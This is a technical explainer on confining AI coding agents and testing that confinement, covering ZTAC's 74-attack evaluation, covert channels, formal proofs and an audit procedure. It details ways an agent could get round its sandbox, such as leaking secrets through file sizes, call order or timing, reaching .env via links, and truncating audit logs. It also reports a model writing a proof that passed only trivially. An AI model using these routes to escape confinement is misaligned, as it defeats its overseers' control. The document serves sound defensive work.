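*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a related approach that separates planning from untrusted data. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks what Commey calls capabilities. These are labels on data values that record where a value came from and who may read it, rather than references to objects.

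Several designs from 2026 continue this work. ACE separates planning from execution, and SEAgent enforces access rules that the agent can't change. The proposed AgenticOS would move the labels into the operating system. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, a trusted layer labels incoming data by source, and at each output it can block the data, remove the sensitive parts or ask a person. Commey leaves combining ZTAC with one of the richer policy systems to future work. Combining it with FIDES makes sense, because ZTAC would confine the runtime that FIDES treats as trusted, and FIDES would add the data labels that ZTAC lacks.

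### Metadata, timing and other side effects

Data can also leave without appearing in any message. ZTAC's sandbox lets agents read file metadata everywhere, which weakens the separation between Ana's two agents. The inside agent could send the number 7,321 by creating a file of that many bytes, and the outside agent could read the file's size without opening it. A few such files would be enough to pass on a password. Running the agents in separate virtual machines with no shared folder closes this route, but then the documentation has to be shared some other way.

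Information-flow tracking misses leaks through the agent's choices. FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the order of its tool calls. Suppose an agent fetches one page of a public website if a password begins with a letter and another page if it begins with a digit. Neither request contains any part of the password, but whoever runs the site learns something about it. Costa and colleagues explain that to prevent this, the harness would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible call after any call that might have read a secret, which they considered too restrictive.

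Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets, and Miller and Shapiro set covert channels aside too. Zhao and colleagues propose to narrow covert channels by padding messages to standard sizes, controlling when they are sent and giving each agent fixed slices of processor time. These measures slow a leak but don't stop it. Slowing a leak enough protects a large database almost as well as stopping it, but an agent sending one bit per minute can still leak a 120-bit key in two hours.

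### What the model has already read

Revoking access to a file doesn't remove its contents from the conversation. The harness resends the conversation history to the model at every step, so a password the agent read in the morning is still available in the afternoon, even if Ana closed the handle at noon. The password may also be in the harness's logs, in a summary that replaced the older messages, and in notes for the next session.

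A harness with labels should therefore keep the label on the conversation after the grant ends, and copy it to any summary or notes. If the password was only in a variable, the main model never saw it, and the harness can delete the variable. Without labels, Ana has to end the session, delete its notes and start again with an empty context before she gives the agent network access.

None of this affects copies on other computers. If the agent read the password in a session that also had a way to send data out, Ana should change the password.

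## Testing and proving the confinement

A file tool with faulty path checks works normally until it receives a path that the checks mishandle, so Ana learns little about her agent's confinement from months of ordinary use. Code review, attack tests, comparisons between the parts that enforce the rules, and mathematical proof give better evidence. Each can cover more cases than the one before it, but takes more work.

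### Finding every call that opens a file

Any line of a harness can call open() with an absolute path, so a reviewer would normally have to read all of it. Directory handles make the job smaller. If the harness opens proj by its path once and starts every later lookup from that handle, the reviewer can concentrate on the few places that still use ordinary paths. With cap-std, a text search for calls to ambient_authority() finds them. In other languages, developers can use a linter, a program that scans source code for forbidden patterns:

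```
forbidden everywhere:   open, stat, delete, rename, mkdir, ... on a plain path
                        starting another program
exception, grants:      may open the directory that the user chose
exception, launcher:    may start programs inside the command sandbox
```

The lint rule has to cover every operation that takes a path, not just open(). It will still miss calls in compiled libraries and in code the harness loads at runtime, so the kernel should block any calls the linter misses.

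Developers can find stray calls to outside paths by running their tests under Landlock or Capsicum's capability mode. Both limit which objects the process can reach, so a stray call fails. Seccomp alone can't do this, even with a filter that refuses open() and openat() and accepts only openat2(). The Linux man-pages show that openat2() takes its restrictions from a structure in memory. A seccomp filter can't read memory, so it would accept a call that left out RESOLVE_BENEATH.

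Code short enough for one person to read still needs more than a review. ZTAC has only 3,164 trusted lines, but Commey kept finding new aliases as he extended his attack tests.

### Tests that inspect the disk

Every attack test needs an oracle, the part that decides whether the attack worked. The tool's own reply makes a poor oracle, because a tool can create a file outside proj and then return an error. A better test puts a canary, a unique random string, in each private file and examines what actually happened:

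```
for each attack:
    rebuild proj and the private files around it
    before = contents, owner and permissions of every outside file
    run the attack
    after  = the same facts again
    the attack succeeded if
        a canary appears in a reply, a log or the network traffic,
        or before and after differ
```

safety-research's *Proof Mechanics*, the documentation for a sandbox benchmark, makes a similar distinction. Its scorer checks whether an attack obtained bytes from outside the sandbox or changed anything there, and rates a change as more severe.

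The tester should also run each attack with the defences off. If it still fails, the attack itself is broken, and its failure against the real system is not evidence that the defences work. Attacks that depend on winning a race need many trials. If none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so it takes roughly 3,000 trials without a success to rule out a race that an attacker wins once in a thousand attempts.

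### ZTAC's 74 attacks

Commey used this method to evaluate ZTAC. He gave an attacking agent a small Python project under git, with a database password and an access key in .env. A second agent, the victim, had its own workspace with a private file. A home directory outside both workspaces contained an SSH key and a shell start-up file. Local servers stood in for permitted and forbidden websites and recorded every request. The test software reset the workspaces, canaries and logs before each attack.

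The attacks ran against five configurations. In the first, the agent had direct access to its tools, and all 74 attacks succeeded, so each attack can reach its goal when nothing stops it. The table shows successes against the other four, with attacks held for a reviewer in brackets:

| Category | Attacks | Tool allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker, no agent sandbox | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
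| Filesystem | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Handoffs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

The allowlist checked path strings, git subcommands and host names. The command sandbox stopped ten more attacks, most of which required a program to write outside the workspace or open a network connection. Like many deployed sandboxes, it let programs read any file and left the agent process unconfined.

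The fifth column shows why a broker needs a sandbox around the agent. With the broker alone, the agent read the SSH key directly, started a shell and truncated the audit log. Once the agent process was also sandboxed, only the two encoded leaks to a permitted site succeeded.

Fourteen attacks ended with a request waiting for a reviewer who never answered. They included the five handoffs, an unreviewed commit and attempts to read .env under four different names. Commey counts these as held rather than blocked, which is fair because a careless reviewer could still approve the requests. When he removed the approval requirement, 13 of the 14 succeeded.

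### What each defence contributed

To find out which parts of ZTAC mattered, Commey removed one defence at a time, or two that overlapped, and repeated the suite. Engineers call this an ablation. The table lists the main ones:

| Removed from full ZTAC | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| Sandbox around the agent | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
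| Classifying the resolved file instead of the requested name | 5 |
| Signatures on requests | 3 |
| Strict checks on network addresses | 3 |
| Sandbox for started programs | 2 |
| Checks on git's arguments and settings | 1 |
| Both of the previous two | 5 |
| Walk through directory handles | 0 |
| Ban on process creation | 0 |
| Both of the previous two | 1 |

A defence can score zero in this table because another defence stops the same attacks. Either the walk or the ban stops the directory swap, so that attack succeeds only when both are removed. The git checks and the program sandbox also overlap. Removing them separately admits three attacks in total, but removing them together admits five, because either defence alone stops the other two.

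The path rules in the program sandbox matter more than the small effect of removing the whole sandbox suggests. When Commey removed the sandbox, the broker refused to run interpreters at all, which blocked the attacks that used Python. When he removed only the path rules, Python still ran and could reach sensitive files in the workspace. Removing the whole sandbox therefore looks safer partly because the agent can do less without it.

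### What ZTAC costs

The agent completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, each a single tool call. It could not start a subprocess, create a virtual environment or read .env from a Python script. With either of the simpler defences, it completed all 46. With ZTAC but no program sandbox, it completed only 35, because ZTAC then had to refuse interpreters.

Commey also ran seven workflows, stopping each at its first failure. ZTAC completed the four that covered adding a feature, writing documentation, generating a report and changing editor settings after a review. It failed the virtual environment, a build that started subprocesses, and an edit followed by a form of git commit that takes files straight from the workspace. Developers do all three routinely, so the workflow result is a better measure of how much ZTAC interferes with normal work than 43 out of 46.

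The delays are small by comparison:

| Operation | Direct | Through ZTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Request that does nothing | – | 4.0 ms |
| Read a small file | 0.011 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Write a small file | 4.0 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Run git status | 2.5 ms | 12.0 ms |
| Run Python | 8.0 ms | 26.4 ms |

Authentication takes about 3.6 of the 4.0 milliseconds. The broker writes each request's one-time number to disk, so nobody can replay the request even after a restart. A model usually takes seconds to choose its next call, so Ana wouldn't notice the difference. Somebody running many agents through one broker might notice, because the broker handles one request at a time and reached only about 300 small reads per second.

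### How much weight the results can bear

One person, Commey, designed ZTAC, wrote the attacks and decided what counted as success. He reports using Claude and Codex to help write the software, the tests and the paper. He has published the code, the raw results and a script that repeats the experiments on a Mac, so others can check the numbers. The results don't show how ZTAC would do against an attacker who thinks differently from him.

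The suite contains one small Python project, and ZTAC runs only on macOS. Commey used fixed scripts for the attacks to separate failures of enforcement from how often a model follows a planted instruction. But a script doesn't adapt when its attack fails. The total of 2 in 74 counts only attack types that he thought of, so it doesn't mean there is a 3% chance of a breach.

The comparison also favours ZTAC somewhat, because eleven of the attacks test signed requests and approvals, which the simpler configurations don't have. Without those eleven, the command sandbox still fails to stop 45 of the remaining 63 attacks, and ZTAC fails to stop 2. The command sandbox only approximates real products, and some of them would do better. For example, Claude Code in its usual modes doesn't automatically approve the agent's writes to .vscode.

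Tests by outsiders are rarer. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and capability designs on a shared benchmark. He also describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under rules that excluded jailbreaks alone and modes with permissions switched off. The contest gave attackers good reason to look where the developers hadn't, but it doesn't measure how secure a product is.

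### Comparing the places that enforce a rule

A harness often enforces the same rule in two places, such as the file tool and the command sandbox. If their results differ, the agent can use the more permissive one. A comparison test sends the same path to both and checks whether the results match.

Commey's 52 comparisons between the broker and the program sandbox also covered nested paths, overlapping rules and file names containing line breaks. He had written down each expected result beforehand, so the tests could reveal errors even when the broker and the sandbox agreed.

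For Ana's file tool, a useful comparison would run the portable walk and openat2() on the same tree:

| Path | Portable walk | openat2() with RESOLVE_BENEATH |
|---|---|---|
| docs/notes.txt | inode 530 | inode 530 |
| docs/plan.txt, a symlink inside proj | the plan's inode | the plan's inode |
| docs/latest, a symlink to .secrets | refuses | refuses |
| docs/settings.txt, a hard link to .env | inode 512 | inode 512 |

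A program can generate thousands of random trees and paths and report any row where the columns differ. This would probably catch a mistake in handling ".." or symlinks. It wouldn't catch the last row, because neither method checks for hard links and so both open the passwords. The expected result for that row has to come from Ana's policy.

### What a proof adds

Testing covers only the cases somebody runs, but a proof can cover every path, however long, and every order in which other programs might change the tree. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

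For the portable walk, the invariant is that every handle the tool holds is either proj or a directory that the tool found as an ordinary entry of an earlier one:

```
start            the only handle is on proj
ordinary name    openat() returns an entry of the current directory
".."             the tool returns to an earlier handle, or refuses
symlink          the tool adds names to its list; no handle changes
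```

None of these steps can break the invariant, so it holds whatever path the model supplies. This proves only the weaker version of the containment property, which allows for a directory being moved during the lookup. The proof assumes that the kernel enforces O_NOFOLLOW and that each string passed to openat() is one ordinary name. If the code splits a path incorrectly, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the code.

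Shapiro and Sam Weber published a proof of this kind for EROS in 2000. They modelled a class of capability systems that includes EROS and defined confinement as a limit on what a program can change. In a 2005 message, Shapiro described the constructor's test as establishing an initial condition. The proof shows that if this condition holds when a program starts, no sequence of permitted operations lets the program affect anything outside, except through capabilities that the customer authorised.

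The proof assumes that programs can reach objects only through capabilities. This is true of the EROS design, which Shapiro calls a pure capability system in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel*, but not of an ordinary Unix process. The proof is also about a model, not the kernel's code, and it doesn't cover covert channels.

seL4, a later capability kernel, has proofs that reach its code. Its developers carried them out in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. In 2009, they proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes. Two further results build on that one:

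- The integrity proof of 2011 shows that a program can change only what the access policy allows, and that programs can't pass capabilities around in a way that exceeds the policy.
- The information-flow proof of 2013 shows that one partition of the system can't learn about another except through channels the policy permits.

Both results assume that the hardware works, that the system starts in a state matching the policy, and that devices can't write to memory on their own. The information-flow proof also requires a fixed schedule for switching between partitions and excludes timing channels. If Ana's agent ran on seL4, these proofs would cover the boundaries between processes. But seL4 has no filesystem, so a separate program would have to look up docs/latest, and its developers would need to prove that it does so correctly.

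### WaVe, a verified runtime with file access

Johnson, Laufer and colleagues (2023) built WaVe, a WebAssembly runtime that gives untrusted programs access to files and the network through WASI. They assumed that the program is malicious and can make any sequence of calls. They proved that it can access only files in its assigned root directory and can't read or write memory outside its own region.

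They used Prusti, a tool that verifies Rust code before anyone runs it. Prusti works with conditions attached to functions. A precondition must hold before a call, and a postcondition must hold after it. For a request to delete a directory, the check works like this:

```
host_path = translate_path(path)
    # postcondition: host_path is inside the program's root
unlinkat(directory, host_path)
    # precondition:  host_path is inside the program's root
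```

Prusti must prove that translate_path always satisfies its postcondition, and that every system call that affects files receives a path that meets the precondition. If a developer forgets a check, the code doesn't compile.

A bug in Wasmer, another WebAssembly runtime, shows the value of this. Wasmer's function for deleting a directory translated and checked the path correctly, but then passed the original, unchecked path to the operating system. Eight other functions used the checked path. A reviewer could easily miss the one that didn't, but a verifier checks every function.

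WaVe has about 7,300 lines of Rust, but a reviewer has to trust only Prusti, a 43-line security policy, and 567 lines that describe what each system call does. Johnson and colleagues tested this description with random system calls and found no errors. They also compared WaVe's behaviour with that of four popular runtimes. WaVe's speed was close to that of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime.

The proof's assumptions exclude several of Ana's problems. Each program must have exclusive access to its root directory, so the proof doesn't apply if her editor changes proj at the same time. The directory may contain only regular files, symlinks and trusted device files, which rules out entries like those in /proc. Each program must also run in a single thread. Ana could meet these conditions by giving the agent a prepared copy of her project and not touching the copy during the session. The tools would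 also have to run as WebAssembly programs, but few of the compilers and test runners that developers use run that way.

### Proofs about agent software

In 2026, several groups applied proof to agents themselves. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

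Their main idea is to assume nothing about the model. In the proof, the model is a function with no body that may return any action the framework defines. Dafny must then show that the framework obeys the policy for all of those actions. The argument has the same form as the seL4 proofs:

```
prove   every step of a simple specification obeys the policy
prove   the framework and the specification start in matching states
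prove   every step of the framework matches a step of the specification
so      every step of the framework obeys the policy
```

The policy allows the agent to read files only under the workspace root, call only listed tools, and run only a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each part of the proof in a few seconds and then translated the verified code into Python.

The guarantee assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework. A direct call to Python's open() would violate this assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox. They also warn that a general shell tool makes the guarantee nearly worthless, because the framework can verify only that it passed on the command. The file rule also leaves a gap for Ana, because it concerns the path in the request, and docs/latest is under the workspace root. Unless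 the code that opens the file also handles symlinks, the agent could read .secrets while obeying the proved rule.

A language model wrote most of the specifications and proofs, which added the risk that a proof could succeed because its statement was empty. For example, "Every file in the log is inside the workspace" is true if the program never adds anything to the log. Moon and Varshney tested for this by damaging the proofs on purpose and checking that Dafny rejected them. In one experiment, the model still left a field unused, which made the safety rule about it trivially true, and the proof passed Dafny and all of the tests for bad specifications. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one event that can occur.

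Other projects are also explicit about what their proofs don't cover. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean, another proof checker, for its formal rules. Lean doesn't check whether the monitor's hooks in the operating system catch every relevant action, so whoever deploys the system has to establish that separately. *PerMIT* (2026) concerns an agent's long-term memory. Lean has checked its rule that access must go through handles, but not some of the arguments about complete runs, which are only written on paper. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) proves properties of a layer that checks permissions in AI workflows, including workflows that never finish.

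WaVe is still the closest of these to what Ana needs, because its proof follows a path all the way to the system call. The agent proofs are more useful for showing that a harness never skips its own permission check.

### Sound designs with faulty code

FreeBSD's O_BENEATH, mentioned earlier, was insecure because of a bug in its code, but the idea behind it was sound and survived almost unchanged. According to the Linux man-pages, Linux's developers modelled RESOLVE_BENEATH on it but avoided the bug, and FreeBSD then based its replacement on the Linux version.

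ZTAC's whole design rests on checking objects instead of names, yet seven of the eight flaws that Commey found in it were mistakes of exactly that kind:

| What went wrong | What fixed it |
|---|---|
| An approval stayed valid after a symlink changed its target | Tying the approval to the resolved file |
| An approved commit could include changes staged later | Tying the approval to the repository's state |
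| A program swapped a directory between the check and the read | The directory-handle walk and the process ban |
| A program renamed an ordinary directory to a protected name | Protecting the directory as well as its contents |
| A new file's name escaped a rule through different letter case | Ignoring case when matching rules |
| Plain git diff stopped working | Using git's own option to disable external diff programs |
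| A file name became part of the sandbox's rules | Escaping every name |
| A program read .env through an existing hard link | Refusing to start programs while such links exist |

Git diff broke because a setting meant to block external programs made git try to run an empty command. This wasn't a security flaw. Commey's list of ordinary operations included only a summary form of git diff, which still worked. The other mistakes were in checks he had treated as internal details. He also closed three gaps of other kinds, including one that let an attacker replay a request after the broker restarted.

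The libraries recommended for safe lookups have had flaws too. In CVE-2025-22873, Go's os.Root failed to recognise one spelling of the parent directory, so it could open the directory above the root, though not the files in it. The bug broke the assumption in the proof sketch above that each string is one ordinary name. Go 1.24.3 corrected how os.Root splits paths, and Go's current code keeps trailing slashes separate from the names it checks.

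CVE-2024-51756 affected cap-std on Windows, where its list of reserved device names was incomplete. A program could therefore open certain devices through a handle that should have given access only to files. Version 3.4.1 added the missing names.

Some weaknesses remain by design and are described only in the documentation. On Unix, os.Root's functions for changing permissions, owners and timestamps have a race condition. If another program replaces the file with a symlink at the right moment, the change may apply to the link instead of its target. Ana's developers should avoid giving the agent those functions. They should also record the exact version of each library they test, because their copy may lack the fix even if the design is correct.

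### An audit procedure

An auditor can examine Ana's harness in the following order. The auditor should run the attacks on a disposable machine with canaries in place of Ana's real secrets.

1. Write down the claim. Name the granted directory, the operations allowed there, and what the adversary controls. Include whether other programs may change the workspace during a call.
2. Record the versions of the harness, its libraries and the operating system, along with every setting that affects permissions. Confirm that the agent can't change those settings.
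3. List every place that opens a path, starts a program or connects to the network. Check the list with a linter, then run the harness under a kernel restriction that blocks anything missing from it.
4. List what the tool process starts with, including open descriptors, environment variables, sockets and services it can contact.
5. Run the attack suite with the defences off to confirm that the attacks work. Then turn the defences on and repeat it.
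6. Run the same paths through the file tools and through a script in the command sandbox. Investigate every difference that the policy doesn't explain.
7. Run ordinary work as well, including a build, a test and a commit. Otherwise a harness that refuses everything would pass.

The evidence has to match the particular claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| File tools stay in the workspace | Device and inode numbers of the opened files, for symlinks, "..", missing files and directory swaps | Error messages from the tool |
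| The limit survives a compromised runtime | A test program that runs inside the agent's own sandbox and calls open() directly | Attacks sent only through the tools |
| Started programs obey the same limits | A script that tries the same paths and also changes permissions on outside files | A list of forbidden commands |
| A rule protects .env under every name | Tests with a symlink, a hard link, other letter case and other Unicode spelling | A test with the name .env |
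| An approval covers one action | Attempts to reuse it, and to change the file or the staged commit before using it | A signed record of the approval |
| Revocation works | An attempt to use an old handle, including from a program that was already running | A message that access has ended |
| The agent leaves no handoff | Running the editor, git and the build on the finished workspace, and checking for effects outside it | A check that all writes stayed in proj |
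| Secrets can't leave | Evidence that no process has both the secrets and a way out, or that labels follow the data | A scan for known key formats |
| A proof applies | The exact theorem, its assumptions, the version of the code, and a deliberately broken version that the verifier rejects | The words "formally verified" |

If the evidence for a row is missing, the auditor should narrow the claim instead of assuming the defence works. For example, if nobody has tested directory swaps, the auditor can claim only that containment holds while no other program changes the workspace.

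The auditor should add a permanent test for every flaw found and rerun the whole suite after each update to the harness, its libraries or the kernel. A new tool needs its own tests before the agent can use it, because a single function that passes an unchecked path to the kernel is enough to break the confinement.
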